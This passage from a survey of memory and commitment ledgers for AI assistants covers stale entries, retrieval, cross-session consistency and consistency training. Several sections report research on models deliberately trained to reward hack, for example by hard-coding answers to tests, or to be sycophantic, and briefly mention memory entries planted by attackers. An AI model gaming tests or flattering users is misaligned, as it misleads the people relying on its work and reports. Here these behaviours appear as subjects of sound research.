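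*TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares explicit and implicit updates in agents that leave a team and later return to find that the others have changed the plan. An update is explicit if it is recorded as replacing or cancelling an earlier entry. It is implicit if it undermines an earlier entry without being recorded as doing so, as when a change of destination makes a train recommendation useless. When an agent returns, the TRACE system first applies the explicit updates. A language model then scans the remaining events for any that might undermine an old entry, and a second step verifies each suspected pair of event and entry. Entries that survive must also be relevant to the agent's current task and come from a known source.

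TRACE gave no consistent advantage on Memora, a benchmark with explicit replacements. On the part of STALE with implicit changes, its overall accuracy was much higher than that of the best of five simpler methods:

| Model | TRACE (percent) | Best simpler method (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 52.3 | 30.0 |
| Gemini-3-flash | 88.8 | 70.3 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 54.4 | 26.9 |

The improvement required more than twice as many tokens. In a smaller test with the Qwen model, CUPMem was more accurate than TRACE, at 81 percent against 59, but it used about two million tokens per case, compared with half a million for TRACE. CUPMem works out the consequences of each change when it stores the new information, whereas TRACE does this only when an agent returns.

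### Dependencies missing from the record

Every method that follows links can withdraw only the conclusions whose links are on record. He, Hu and colleagues' proof covers "recorded dependents", so it would still hold for a map that lacked half of the real dependencies. A missing link can also make a claim look more secure. If the Interpreter enters "one machine should do" without its reasons, the walk finds no supporting entry that could fail, so the recommendation passes until someone challenges it directly. A ledger should therefore distinguish an entry that rests on no others from one whose reasons are unknown.

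Wang, Wu and colleagues measured how much missing links matter. In the main Tether test, the user always explained what an object rested on in the same message that asked for its verification. In a further test, that explanation could come in a separate session:

| When the user explained the dependency | Links recorded (percent) | Failing objects published (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Same session as the verification | 100 | 0.6 |
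| Earlier session | 84 | 9.4 |
| Later session | 66 | 22.1 |

The agent published 1 of 370 failing objects when every link in the chain was on record, and 40 of 81 when at least one was missing. An ordinary memory of separate facts still did much worse, at 57 to 63 percent. But people often give their reasons and their conclusions at different times, so the less favourable results are probably more realistic for a commitment ledger.

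Tether's results also depend on the model that writes the entries. When Qwen3.5-35B-A3B both wrote the entries and acted as the agent, Tether published 30 percent of the objects whose failure lay further back. About half of these errors involved a missing link. In the other half, the model had never recorded the failure itself, so there was nothing to pass along. A stronger model also left failures unrecorded when the researchers replayed 24 real security advisories for software libraries. If the user mentioned an advisory only incidentally, the writing model often left the affected versions marked as passing, and the agent published about two-thirds of them, with or without Tether's links.

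Dependencies are harder to find when the conversation does not state them. On StateChangeBench, StateGraph's first stage proposed only 62.5 percent of the true links, and later stages can't recover the links it misses. The same language model proposes the links, verifies them and looks for alternative support, so it may repeat a misunderstanding at each stage. People also find the task difficult. Two annotators agreed only moderately on the type of dependency (0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement), although they agreed perfectly on how many steps a change should spread.

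An assistant can avoid part of the problem by recording its reasons when it makes a recommendation, instead of leaving another program to reconstruct them later. The recorded reasons may still not be the ones that produced the recommendation. When mistakes would be serious, withdrawing all earlier passes after any failure is cruder but offers more protection. In the test with separate sessions, this rule required 0.85 checks per object, compared with 0.60 for Tether, and the agent published none of the 451 objects whose failure lay further back. The rule needs no links, although somebody still has to record the failure. Wang, Wu and colleagues advise an agent that must avoid even one bad publication to go further and verify everything whenever its links may be incomplete.

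## Reading the ledger back: whether the model acts on its record

Even a complete and current ledger can fail to affect the model's next answer. If the model made a recommendation on Monday, the software has to find it in the ledger on Tuesday and place it in the context, and the model has to take it into account when it replies. The search may miss the entry, or the model may receive it and answer without using it. The model may also follow an entry that is wrong or no longer applies.

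Fixing the second problem can worsen the third. Zhou and colleagues estimate that the harm from stale entries grows with the probability that the agent follows what it retrieves, and that the benefit from sound entries depends on the same probability.

### Finding the entry

In *RAG in a Trenchcoat*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a deliberately simple memory called BRIDGE, which shows how stored text is usually used to answer a request. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means searching a collection of text and adding the best matches to the model's input. BRIDGE cuts past conversations into blocks, and a language model writes a note on each. When a request arrives, the software ranks the blocks once by similarity of meaning and once by shared words. A block in place *a* on one list and place *b* on the other scores 1/(60 + *a*) + 1/(60 + *b*). A block that ranks 15th on both lists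 therefore scores 0.0267, slightly more than the 0.0259 for a block that ranks third on one list and 40th on the other.

The ten best blocks go into the context in chronological order, three as original text and seven as notes. When Liu and colleagues ordered the blocks by relevance instead, accuracy fell by 7.7 points on questions about facts that had changed. When they left out the original text, accuracy fell by 30.2 points on questions about the assistant's own statements. The second drop is another reason for a ledger to link each entry to the exact wording.

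An agent that decides when to search may not search at all. In *BlindToChange*, Pruthi (2026) asked web-searching agents for recommendations in cases where a recent event had ruled out the obvious candidate, such as a museum that had temporarily closed. The agents scored up to 27.5 points lower than when the question mentioned the event. In more than half of the failures, they had not searched directly for whether the relevant fact had changed. The test concerns the web, but an agent with an optional ledger could easily make the same mistake. It seems safer for the software to search the ledger before every reply. Baldelli and colleagues similarly got better results when the software updated private notes every turn.

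Models have become better at finding a fact in a long context. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated 50 well-known experiments on 20 models and found that by September 2026 models had largely stopped missing facts in the middle of long inputs. They had less difficulty than before with instructions spread over several turns, but some remained. Models can still recall a long shared history poorly, however. Wu (2026), in *Best Friends, Not Forever*, tested four models as AI companions in 2,008 synthetic conversations. The models correctly answered 44.4 percent of questions about the course of the conversation, and no memory setting consistently solved the problem.

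### An entry that changes nothing

Most memory tests consist of questions about the past, such as what rule the team adopted. Liu and colleagues instead requested new work that an old rule applied to. In one scenario, a user discussing an incident mentions in passing that every public endpoint (an address that outside programs send requests to) must limit the rate of requests. Several sessions later, the user asks for a new password-reset endpoint without mentioning the rule. The answer passes only if the new endpoint has a rate limit.

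BRIDGE retrieved the rule in all 20 scenarios that the researchers checked, but the model did not reliably apply it. The model already had instructions to apply remembered conventions even when the request did not mention them, so another general reminder would probably not have helped much. Showing all ten blocks as original text, instead of only three, raised the score for applying rules by 13 points in each of two runs. Displaying the retrieved rule more prominently closed most of the gap between BRIDGE and the best system without changing what BRIDGE stored or retrieved.

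LangMem, which stores short, separate facts, did best on these tests. It gives each rule its own entry, whereas in BRIDGE a rule may be one clause in a note about an incident. LangMem did worse when the user had never stated the rule, for example when the history showed four incidents handled by the same steps and the user asked how to handle a fifth. Splitting the history into facts had discarded the form of the pattern. Recommendations and promises are explicit statements, so a commitment ledger should benefit from LangMem's format.

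Sometimes the model has to draw a small inference from an entry before it can use it. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026) tests whether assistants realize that a planned event is over when the user returns after a long break. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered all 70 direct questions about dates correctly, but in ordinary replies written 30 or 120 days after the event, it still treated the event as upcoming in 21 of 25 cases. When the researchers told the models how the dates related, none of the 189 replies contained this mistake. If the assistant promised a reading list for 8 October and the student returns on 29 October, the software should therefore write "three weeks overdue" in the context rather than leave the model to compare the dates.

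### Events that imply a change

Inferring what a new event means for an older statement is harder. Suppose the student says she prefers evening classes and later mentions she has started working nights. She has not withdrawn the preference, but most people would realize it probably no longer holds.

A December 2026 study tested nine models on 27,720 items of this general kind. When users said outright that a preference had changed, the models complied almost perfectly. When an event implied the change, the models chose the new preference in 2.2 to 13.3 percent of cases, while people did so in 93.3 percent. These figures come from Barlark's *Your Assistant Remembers Everything You Said and Believes None of What Happened* (2026), a summary written by a language model, so they are less reliable than the study itself.

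The models scored significantly below chance, so they must have been favouring a wrong option, presumably the preference the user had originally stated. According to Barlark, the researchers ruled out difficulty retrieving facts from a long context, and giving the models more computation at answer time did not solve the problem. The researchers also scored the models' written reasoning blind and found that models that had correctly worked out what the event meant were no more likely to act on it than those that hadn't. Storing a model's reasoning in a ledger would therefore not guarantee that its advice reflected that reasoning.

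Presenting the same material as an ordinary conversation instead of an evaluation raised accuracy by 52 points, so the very low scores partly reflect the task's framing. But under the conversational framing, the models also began to override preferences that users had stated explicitly, so the change replaced some errors with errors of the opposite kind.

People do not always agree on what an event implies, either. *HorizonBench* (2026), a benchmark in which life events change simulated users' preferences, includes a check on 36 items where the event was the only evidence of the new preference. The majority of three annotators picked the intended answer on 83.3 percent of them, against 20 percent by chance. Software that rewrote an entry whenever an event seemed to imply a change would be wrong about one time in six, even if it judged as well as the annotators. The assistant would do better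 to mark the student's preference as uncertain and ask whether evenings still suit her.

### Corrections that leave the old answer in place

A model can also acknowledge an explicit correction and still produce an answer shaped by its first guess. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for help polishing a memo for "tomorrow's review". The assistant assumes the review is a board meeting and writes in an upbeat, strategic style. The user then explains that it is an engineering postmortem, a meeting about why a software rollout failed. The assistant adds the causes of the failure but keeps the reassuring tone, which is wrong for a postmortem.

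They describe the problem in terms of Bayes' rule. If *z* is a possible meaning of the request, *D* is the dialogue so far and *c* is the clarification, an assistant should update its probabilities by

*p*(*z* | *D*, *c*) ∝ *p*(*c* | *z*, *D*) × *p*(*z* | *D*).

Suppose the assistant initially considers the two kinds of review equally likely, and the clarification is 19 times as probable if the user means a postmortem. The clarification then lowers the probability of a board meeting from 50 percent to 5 percent. If the assistant had already become 99 percent sure of a board meeting, the same clarification would lower that only to 84 percent. The formula describes the models' behavior, not probabilities measured inside them. It shows why a model that settles on one meaning too early can keep that meaning even after a clear correction.

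To test this, Lin, Li and colleagues wrote ambiguous writing, planning and coding tasks and varied when the models received the clarification. The percentages of tasks completed successfully were:

| Model | Everything at once | Clarification first | Ambiguous request first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 54.2 | 50.0 | 42.8 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 62.3 | 55.4 | 45.7 |

The final information was equivalent in every column. Gemini-2.5-Pro's answers met about 74 percent of the explicit constraints throughout, so they could follow the stated requirements and still miss the purpose of the task. The researchers also scored how much of the rejected interpretation survived in the final answer. The score was 0.125 for writing, 0.141 for planning and 0.256 for coding. Their explanation is that a writer can edit a wrong assumption out of a paragraph, but in a program the assumption affects the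 data structures and the connections between parts.

Order effects alone are weak evidence for this account, as Lin, Li and colleagues acknowledge, because models may give more weight to whatever comes last. Gemini-2.5-Pro also judged the answers, including its own. The interventions are more informative. Explicitly cancelling the earlier interpretation reduced its traces, and resolving the uncertainty before writing any answer eliminated them in a small test.

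Newer models still repeat rejected answers, though less often. In *The Cost of Conversation* (2026), models answered questions about videos as they received clues one at a time. Fourteen open-weight models repeated their last answer in 29 to 65 percent of cases where a new clue contradicted it. Four leading commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.3, did so in 15 to 29 percent of such cases and switched to an answer that fit the clues in 39 to 62 percent.

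Lin, Li and colleagues warn that a ledger could make this worse if it allows only one settled version of each fact. If "The memo is for a board meeting" is entered as in force, every later session will start from a guess recorded as fact. They want systems to record whether an assumption is tentative, confirmed, unresolved or invalidated. After a correction, the assistant should also write a new answer from the corrected entries, because editing the old draft keeps any structure that came from the wrong assumption.

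### Following the record too closely

If earlier replies can mislead a model, leaving them out might improve its answers. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, tested this on real conversations with chat assistants, on subjects from mathematics to creative writing. Four models, from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2, continued each conversation with the full history and with four reduced versions of it. GPT-5 then compared the replies with those based on the full history:

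| What the model saw besides the new request | Result compared with the full history |
|---|---|
| User's messages and a one-sentence summary of each reply | Often better |
| Only the latest exchange | Often as good |
| User's messages without the replies | Somewhat lower quality, equally on topic |
| Nothing | Much worse |

One reason is that many requests do not depend on the history. The researchers found that 36.4 percent of users' later messages could stand alone. Another is that models copy from their earlier replies. In one conversation, a user asked for code that used the UMAP method to group data, and later asked for a different method, t-SNE. With its earlier code in the context, the model carried over a distance measure that was wrong for the new program. It wrote the program correctly when that code was left out.

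The study compared the quality of replies and whether they stayed on topic, but not whether they agreed with earlier advice. The assistant could give the student a clear, relevant answer on Tuesday that contradicted Monday's, and the study would not have detected the contradiction. Some requests also need the earlier reply, as when a user who has asked for references says that the second one doesn't work. The most useful result for a ledger is that one-sentence summaries worked. They keep the assistant's side of the conversation in about the form of a ledger entry and leave out text that the model might copy.

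Short entries can still do harm if the model applies them too widely. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) examines answers that omit information a user needs for a decision. With neutral memory, 4 to 16 percent of answers missed a critical item. In one test, a user organizing a garage or planning a dinner said they got anxious and were hopeless with numbers and forms. The models saved this in their notes in 78 to 100 percent of cases. When later memory described a user this way but contained no request to change the answers, three models omitted critical items 7 to 12 percentage points more often.

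Even if the note about anxiety is accurate, the model should not treat it as a reason to withhold information such as the fee for missing a deadline. Users would often have no way of noticing the omission. Whether the preference came from the user, the model's own inference or text planted on a web page, the answers did not show that anything had been left out. An entry should therefore state its scope, so that a preference for short replies affects their length but not which warnings they include.

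Models vary greatly in how consistently they stick to their earlier decisions. Lee and Park (2026), in *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models*, gave models decision problems in Korean about students' dilemmas, then put each model's previous output back into its context and measured how often it reversed its decision. The flip rate ranged from 0.01, where a model almost always keeps its earlier decision, to 0.85, where it usually reverses it, so the record would not keep its advice stable.

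A model that never flips will also preserve its mistakes, much as BeliefBank's reminders could pass an early wrong answer on to later ones. Lee and Park measured only consistency, but they did reduce flipping by having the model sort the information into facts, inferences and signals of emotion or priority before deciding. In the newer group of models, the average flip rate fell from 0.385 to 0.069.

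Lee and Park also tested a sham version with a similar structure but no meaningful categories. They estimated that structure accounted for about 45 percent of the improvement in how consistently models repeated an answer, and the categories for the rest. Only the real categories both made answers more consistent and reduced flipping. When the sorted information was fixed in advance, models gave almost identical results each time, so most of the instability arose during sorting. A ledger could store what the assistant treated as fact and what it inferred, so that the information would not have to be sorted again in the next session.

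### When an elaborate memory is worth having

BRIDGE has no procedure for replacing outdated entries, no graph of connections and no step that reflects on earlier notes. On ordinary tests of recall, it still matched or beat systems that have these features. It scored 0.370 on the BEAM benchmark, compared with 0.345 for LIGHT, and came 1.4 points behind the more complex EmergenceMem on LongMemEval, within the margin of error. On EverMemBench, whose histories run to about a million tokens, it beat MemOS by 5.7 or 6.3 points, depending on the model. Liu and colleagues took the other systems' scores from published reports, where the settings differed somewhat, so the small gaps mean little. The results still suggest that a developer who only needs an assistant to recall what someone said should try simple retrieval first.

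Turning a user's history into a profile may add less than the history itself. *JARVIS-Bench* (2026) tested 54 models on preferences that users had never stated directly. Giving the models the user's history raised average accuracy from 34.8 to 47.2 percent, and adding a profile of the user's persona raised it only another 3.5 points.

More elaborate systems become useful when entries disagree. *CAPTURE* (2026) presents a memory designed to distinguish real changes of preference from false entries that an attacker has planted, and compares it on HorizonBench with a method that mainly retrieves recent text. The two followed changed preferences about equally well (0.78 for CAPTURE and 0.79 for the simpler method), but CAPTURE scored 0.72 on resolving contradictions, compared with 0.58 for the simpler method. Taking the newest statement works as long as that statement is right. When it may be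 a mistake, a joke or an attack, the memory needs another basis for choosing.

### Checking an action against the record

Software can also use a record without relying on the model to read it. *Turning Interaction History into Execution State* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes Ledger, a system that does this for coding agents. It records actions, not commitments. Coding agents often read a file, change it and later rely on the version they first saw, or repeat a search whose result can't have changed. Ledger uses a conventional program, with no language model calls, to track which parts of each file the agent has seen, what it has modified and which commands it has run.

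Each file has a counter that goes up whenever the agent edits it, and a global counter goes up after any tracked change. Suppose the agent reads file F when F's counter is at 2 and the global counter is at 7. If it then edits F, the counters become 3 and 8, which shows that the earlier reading may be out of date. If it edits another file instead, F's counter stays at 2 but the global counter still becomes 8. Ledger no longer guarantees that the earlier reading is current, because a change elsewhere may affect how F works in the program.

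Ledger uses the records at two points. Before the model chooses an action, the "inform" path appends a short list to its context, showing recently modified files and what the agent has already read. Ledger rewrites this list at every step so old versions don't pile up. After the model proposes a command, the "govern" path checks it before it runs. Ledger can let the command through, run it with a warning that it may repeat earlier work, or block it and point to a previous result that is still valid and visible. It blocks only repeated reading and searching. Rerunning a test gets at most a warning, since the agent may have a reason for it.

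Wang, Xu and colleagues tested the system on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. *Ledger and the Execution State Blindspot*, a blog post about the system, gives the number of problems solved with each part:

| Version | GPT-5 mini | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without Ledger | 281 | 379 |
| Inform only | 320 | 385 |
| Govern only | 321 | 402 |
| Both | 321 | 405 |

The full system also cut costs by 29 percent with GPT-5 mini and 32 percent with MiniMax. Adding it to OpenAI's coding agent Codex raised the share of problems solved by 3.4 percentage points and cut costs by 24 percent. Wang, Xu and colleagues attribute most of the gain in problems solved to the govern path. The MiniMax results are consistent with this, since the list alone added only six solutions. With GPT-5 mini, however, either path alone produced nearly the whole gain, so for that model a clear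 statement of what was still current worked as well as a check on its commands.

An assistant could use a similar check on advice. Before the student saw Tuesday's reply, the software would compare the draft with Monday's recommendation, and return the draft for revision if it reversed the recommendation without explanation. This check would be much less reliable than Ledger's comparison of counters, because language models that look for contradictions raise false alarms. It is therefore safer to warn the model and let it explain the reversal or correct the draft than to block the reply.

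### Records passed from one model to another

An operator may replace the model between Monday and Tuesday, and the new model may lean towards different advice. Entries like those in Ledger transfer easily. The developers used the same kind of record with different models and agents, and "this file has changed since the last reading" means the same thing whichever one reads it. A recommendation is harder to transfer because it reflects the earlier model's judgement.

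Huang and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on this. In their main experiment, the earlier replies came from the original conversations, so the tested models were usually continuing from another assistant's words, and removing those replies lowered quality somewhat. When the tested model had written the earlier replies itself, removing them often made little difference. One possible explanation is that a model can largely reconstruct its own earlier replies from the user's messages, but not another model's. If so, the record becomes more valuable when the model changes. However, the experiment was not designed to test this, and the judge's preferences may have affected the result.

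The new model should keep the promises in the ledger but may reconsider the advice. A promise still binds the operator, so the student should get her reading list whichever model now runs the assistant. If the new model thinks the evening course is a poor choice, it should say that the assistant previously recommended the course and explain why its assessment differs. To do that, it needs the original reasons for the recommendation. Without them, it could only repeat advice it cannot evaluate or contradict that advice without explanation.

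The operator also has to test the display again. With flip rates as far apart as 0.01 and 0.85, a prominent reminder that one model needs may cause its successor to follow every old entry without question. Each entry should also name the model and version that wrote it, since "the assistant" no longer identifies one speaker. If the operator later discovers that one version tended to record guesses as facts, it can find and check that version's entries.

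## Whether a ledger makes the model reliable or hides its incoherence

Suppose a model answers each yes-or-no question correctly with probability 0.8, independently in each session. Two sessions disagree on a question with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. If a ledger stores the first answer to each question and the assistant always repeats it, disagreement falls to zero. Accuracy stays at 0.8, because a fifth of the first answers were wrong and the assistant repeats those too.

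Majority voting improves accuracy. If each of three independent answers has a 0.8 chance of being correct, all three are correct with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are correct with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The most common answer is therefore correct with probability 0.896. An operator can combine voting with a ledger by taking a vote in the first session and storing the winner.

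| What the assistant does | Two sessions disagree (percent) | Accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers afresh each time | 32 | 80 |
| Repeats its first answer | 0 | 80 |
| Takes a new vote of three each time | 19 | 90 |
| Takes one vote of three and repeats the winner | 0 | 90 |

Users can't tell the second row from the fourth by looking for contradictions. They can notice a contradiction without knowing the right answer, but not a consistent mistake. A ledger that only repeats first answers therefore removes the sign of unreliability that users are most likely to see, without correcting the errors.

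### When sessions share their mistakes

The assumption of independence is generous, because every session uses the same weights. If training left the model with a misconception, it will probably give the same wrong answer each time. The next table compares three ways of spreading the errors over many questions, all with an average accuracy of 80 percent:

| How the errors fall | Two sessions disagree (percent) | Accuracy of a vote of three (percent) | Accuracy when two sessions agree (percent) |
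|---|---|---|---|
| Independently, on every question | 32 | 90 | 94 |
| Always wrong on a tenth of questions, right 8 times in 9 on the rest | 18 | 87 | 86 |
| Always wrong on a fifth of questions, always right on the rest | 0 | 80 | 80 |

In the second row, no number of votes can raise accuracy above 90 percent. Voting lowers accuracy on questions the model usually gets wrong. If the model is right 30 percent of the time, the majority of three answers is right 22 percent of the time.

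A model's errors seem to be largely shared across samples. In tests by Salla and colleagues, voting over 20 samples raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 0.80 to only 0.86. If the errors had been independent, accuracy would have risen above 0.99.

Some kinds of error repeat much more reliably than others. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, studied models that they had trained to misbehave. Some learned reward hacking, which means satisfying the letter of a task while defeating its purpose, for example by hard-coding the answers to a program's tests. Others learned sycophancy. If a user said, "I think GCD(48, 18) is 8. Is that right?", a sycophantic model would say yes, although the greatest common divisor is 6.

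Africa and Mani measured how much the output distributions of an 8-billion- and a 70-billion-parameter model differed on the same prompts. The difference was about ten times larger for reward hacking than for sycophancy. Reward hacks took many forms, while sycophantic replies followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise. This evidence is indirect because it compares two models rather than two sessions of one model, but it suggests that checking for disagreement would miss much of the sycophancy.

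### Disagreement as a warning

When errors are at least partly independent, an operator can use disagreement between sessions to identify which answers to distrust. In the first row of the table above, two sessions agree on 68 percent of questions and are right on 94 percent of those. On the other 32 percent, exactly one session is right, so either answer has a 50 percent chance of being correct. The operator could send those questions to a person. Jung and colleagues similarly discarded explanations on which GPT-3 was inconsistent.

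Showing the second session the first answer from the ledger removes this signal, because the second session no longer answers independently. The coin-toss questions then look the same as the others, and the operator knows only that the answers are right 80 percent of the time on average.

The model's own confidence may not be a good replacement for checking whether its answers disagree. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, cite findings that language models are often overconfident and that reinforcement learning can make this worse. They describe testing a model's stated confidence by asking how likely it is to answer a question correctly, sampling many answers, and comparing the estimate with the share that are right. This test requires knowing the right answer, whereas checking for disagreement does not.

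Africa and Mani also tested whether scores could separate good outputs from bad ones. They sorted candidate answers into ten groups by a score, such as the probability the model assigned to its own text or the rating from a separate ranking model. For most combinations of method and misbehaviour, the rate of misbehaviour differed by less than ten percentage points across the groups. They measured misbehaviour, not factual error, but the result is a reason to be careful about judging an answer by a single score.

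An operator can keep the warning by having the software sometimes repeat the question with the ledger entry hidden. If the new answer differs from the entry, the software marks the entry as doubtful and requests more answers or a person's judgement. This takes an extra call to the model, so it may be worth doing only for advice with serious consequences. The user can still receive one consistent answer while the operator investigates.

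### Judging the whole system

Operators run the model and its ledger together, so it may seem fairer to judge them together. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, review the memory stores, reusable instructions and tool interfaces that developers build around language models. They argue that agents become reliable through both these structures and better models, and that many of the largest gains have come without changing the model.

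The cognitive scientist Donald Norman argued that a good external aid changes the task. A shopping list lets the shopper recognize items instead of recalling them, without improving their memory. Similarly, an assistant with Monday's recommendation in its context only has to read it and judge whether it still applies, which is usually easier than arriving at the same advice again.

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers made a stronger claim in *The Extended Mind* (1998), which Zhou and colleagues cite. Their example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes what he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up its address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was there even before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for other people. He always carries it, can consult it easily and trusts its contents.

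An assistant's ledger often fails these conditions. The search may miss an entry, and at least one model in Lee and Park's tests reversed most of its recorded decisions. Such a model doesn't use the record the way Otto uses his notebook. Zhou and colleagues adopt the engineering lesson without endorsing the claim about minds. A ledger doesn't depend on that claim either, because it records commitments rather than beliefs.

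On this view, a ledger hides nothing. Otto would be lost without his notebook, but that doesn't mean he is faking a good memory. The student uses the model and the ledger as one system, so that system's answers are the ones that affect her.

The reply is that accuracy is also a property of the whole system, and in the opening calculation the ledger leaves it unchanged. If Otto's notebook contains a wrong address, he will go to the wrong place every time. Zhou and colleagues describe how a corrupted memory entry can lead an agent to save a faulty procedure, which adds more bad entries to the memory when the agent uses it. They also acknowledge that most benchmarks measure only whether an agent completes its task, and so can't show how much of its success comes from the structures around the model. Their review gives good reasons to evaluate the whole system but doesn't establish how reliable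 any particular system is.

### Where the ledger does not reach

Perrier and Bennett (2025) argue in *Position: Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* that external memory and tools partly mask a language model's instability without removing it. The model is stateless and partly random, it can change its answer after a small change in wording, and it learns about the world only through text. A memory gives it more text to read, but it can still produce an answer that contradicts that text.

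In the opening example, suppose the software finds Monday's answer and the model repeats it in 90 percent of later sessions, while in the other 10 percent the model answers afresh. A later session then contradicts Monday's answer with probability 0.1 × 0.32, or about 3 percent. After weeks without a contradiction, the student might reasonably think the assistant is almost always right, although its accuracy is still 80 percent. When the search fails to match her phrasing, she won't know that the model is answering without the ledger.

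Perrier and Bennett consider the objection that people and companies are inconsistent too. They answer that a person remains the same person no matter how others describe them, and that stable legal practices hold a company together, whereas a change of prompt can alter an agent's apparent goals. They also consider the objection that only performance matters. They accept that instability may have limited consequences in some uses but think it could be harmful in complex, high-stakes ones.

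Their paper is an argument with no measurements of its own, and some of its claims look too strong. For example, they conjecture that a more stable system must be less versatile. Yet in the survey by Lopez-Sola and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 disagreed with itself about a quarter as often as DeepSeek V4 Flash, and it would be surprising if Opus 5 were the less versatile of the two.

They also say that memory, tools and planning all rely on text passing through the model. This is true of a reminder in the context but not of every safeguard. The coding system Ledger can block a command after comparing two counters, whatever the model has written. Promises could be protected in a similar way. If the assistant owes the student a reading list on Thursday, an ordinary scheduling program can send it. Their warning applies mainly to advice and factual claims, which the model has to put into words each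 time.

### Training for consistency

Pres and colleagues would change the model itself. Developers usually train and grade a model on one answer at a time, so no single grade can reveal that two answers conflict. They propose to train on groups of related answers. For two related questions *x*₁ and *x*₂ with answers *y*₁ and *y*₂, a consistency function φ equals 0 if the answers fit together and −1 if they don't. Training then tries to maximize

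*L*(θ) + λ · E[φ(*x*₁, *y*₁, *x*₂, *y*₂)].

Here θ stands for the model's weights, *L* for an ordinary training objective such as reproducing good answers, E for the average over sampled answers, and λ for the importance of consistency.

The pair might be the student's question with and without a hint that she hopes to hear yes. The advice should be the same if her hopes are irrelevant to whether the course suits her. Other pairs should get different answers, as when one statement rules out the other. The method can also compare what a model says about its own conduct with what it does. For example, if it says it would refuse one request but not another, the developers can send it both and check.

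Pres and colleagues argue that this is practical because judging whether two answers agree is much easier than writing a good answer. It could also help with questions that aren't recorded in any ledger. It doesn't rule out using a ledger, since they count software that filters out inconsistent answers as another way to enforce the same conditions.

*The consistency term only teaches a language model to agree with itself.* If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability *p*, the average of φ over two sessions is −2*p*(1 − *p*). This average reaches its maximum, zero, when the model is either always right or always wrong. Training on this term alone pushes *p* towards 1 if it starts at 0.8, but towards 0 if it starts at 0.3. It therefore makes the model's more common answer permanent, much as a majority vote over a very large number of samples would.

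That is why Pres and colleagues keep the ordinary objective *L* in the formula. They also warn of consistency by abstention, in which a model might satisfy the consistency term by becoming so cautious that it never says anything definite. They acknowledge that a model whose conduct agrees with its explanations may still be dishonest.

A consistency rule can also penalize correct answers. To keep facts consistent, the paper suggests that when two statements contradict each other, the model should call one true and the other false. But if a course meets only on Friday, "the course meets only on Tuesday" and "the course meets only on Thursday" are both false, and the rule would penalize a model for correctly calling both statements false. The rule is safe when the developers already know that one of the statements is true, as in the paper's example of teaching a model a new fact.

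### Evidence on consistency training

Calanzone and colleagues had earlier trained a small model to follow logical rules, which made it more consistent and more accurate without a solver at answer time. The rules helped most when training facts were scarce. With 5 percent of the facts, the model reached 92 percent consistency when trained with the rules and 82 percent when trained on the facts alone. With 75 percent of the facts, both methods reached 98 percent. Training examples would usually be scarce for an assistant that gives advice on almost anything.

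Africa and Mani tested seven kinds of consistency training on their misbehaving models, in more than 600 runs. In five of them, the model writes its own training answers, for example by sampling three answers and keeping the one it assigns the highest probability. The other two use pairs of prompts, one plain and one that also contains a likely trigger for the misbehaviour, such as a user's wrong suggestion. Output matching trains the model to answer the prompt with the trigger as it answered the plain one. Activation matching trains the model to have similar activations, the numbers it computes while reading, for both prompts.

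| Misbehaviour | Runs in which training reduced it, all methods (percent) | Average change with activation matching (points) | Average change with output matching (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63 | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Harmful behaviour spreading from narrow training | 72 | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Reliance on misleading cues in the data | 50 | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 25 | +18.8 | +10.0 |

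The explanation for sycophancy fits the calculation with *p*. These models were already often sycophantic on the plain prompts, so matching their answers across the two prompts spread the fault further. Africa and Mani propose that consistency training suppresses brittle misbehaviour, which changes with the prompt or sampling method, and strengthens stable misbehaviour.

However, training models on a single answer to each prompt, without selecting or revising anything, still reduced reward hacking and did not increase sycophancy. Part of the improvement therefore came from training on the model's own text, while the increase in sycophancy seems to have come from scoring and revision.

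The danger may also be smaller for instruction-tuned models. Consistency training raised sycophancy by about 20 points in the Llama base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, and left it almost unchanged in the instruction-tuned versions. Africa and Mani induced all the faults deliberately, so faults that arise naturally may respond differently. Pres and colleagues themselves cite these findings as a sign that consistency training can amplify sycophancy.

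Trained consistency also may not carry over to new situations. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape the character of Anthropic's model Claude have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If consistency training has the same weakness, a model might give consistent answers to the kinds of question used in training but contradict itself elsewhere. Calanzone and colleagues tested their model on animals and plants it had not seen in training, but with the same set of rules, so their results don't settle this.

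Training sometimes carries over to new situations. In experiments Anthropic published in May 2026, training on examples close to a test of misbehaviour improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Training on documents about Claude's principles, stories of AIs behaving well and conversations giving ethical advice did improve behaviour in very different situations. This work and Lindsey's remark concern alignment in general, not self-consistency, but they suggest that developers should teach a model why two answers conflict, as well as training it on pairs of answers, and should test it on unfamiliar subjects.

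Even successful training would not replace a ledger for promises. Zhou and colleagues recommend keeping fast-changing information outside the model, because software can update a record immediately, while retraining takes far longer. A promise the assistant made to one student on Monday is an extreme case of such information. A perfectly consistent model might make her the same promise again on Tuesday, but its weights would contain no record of the first one.

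### Is having said something a reason to keep saying it?

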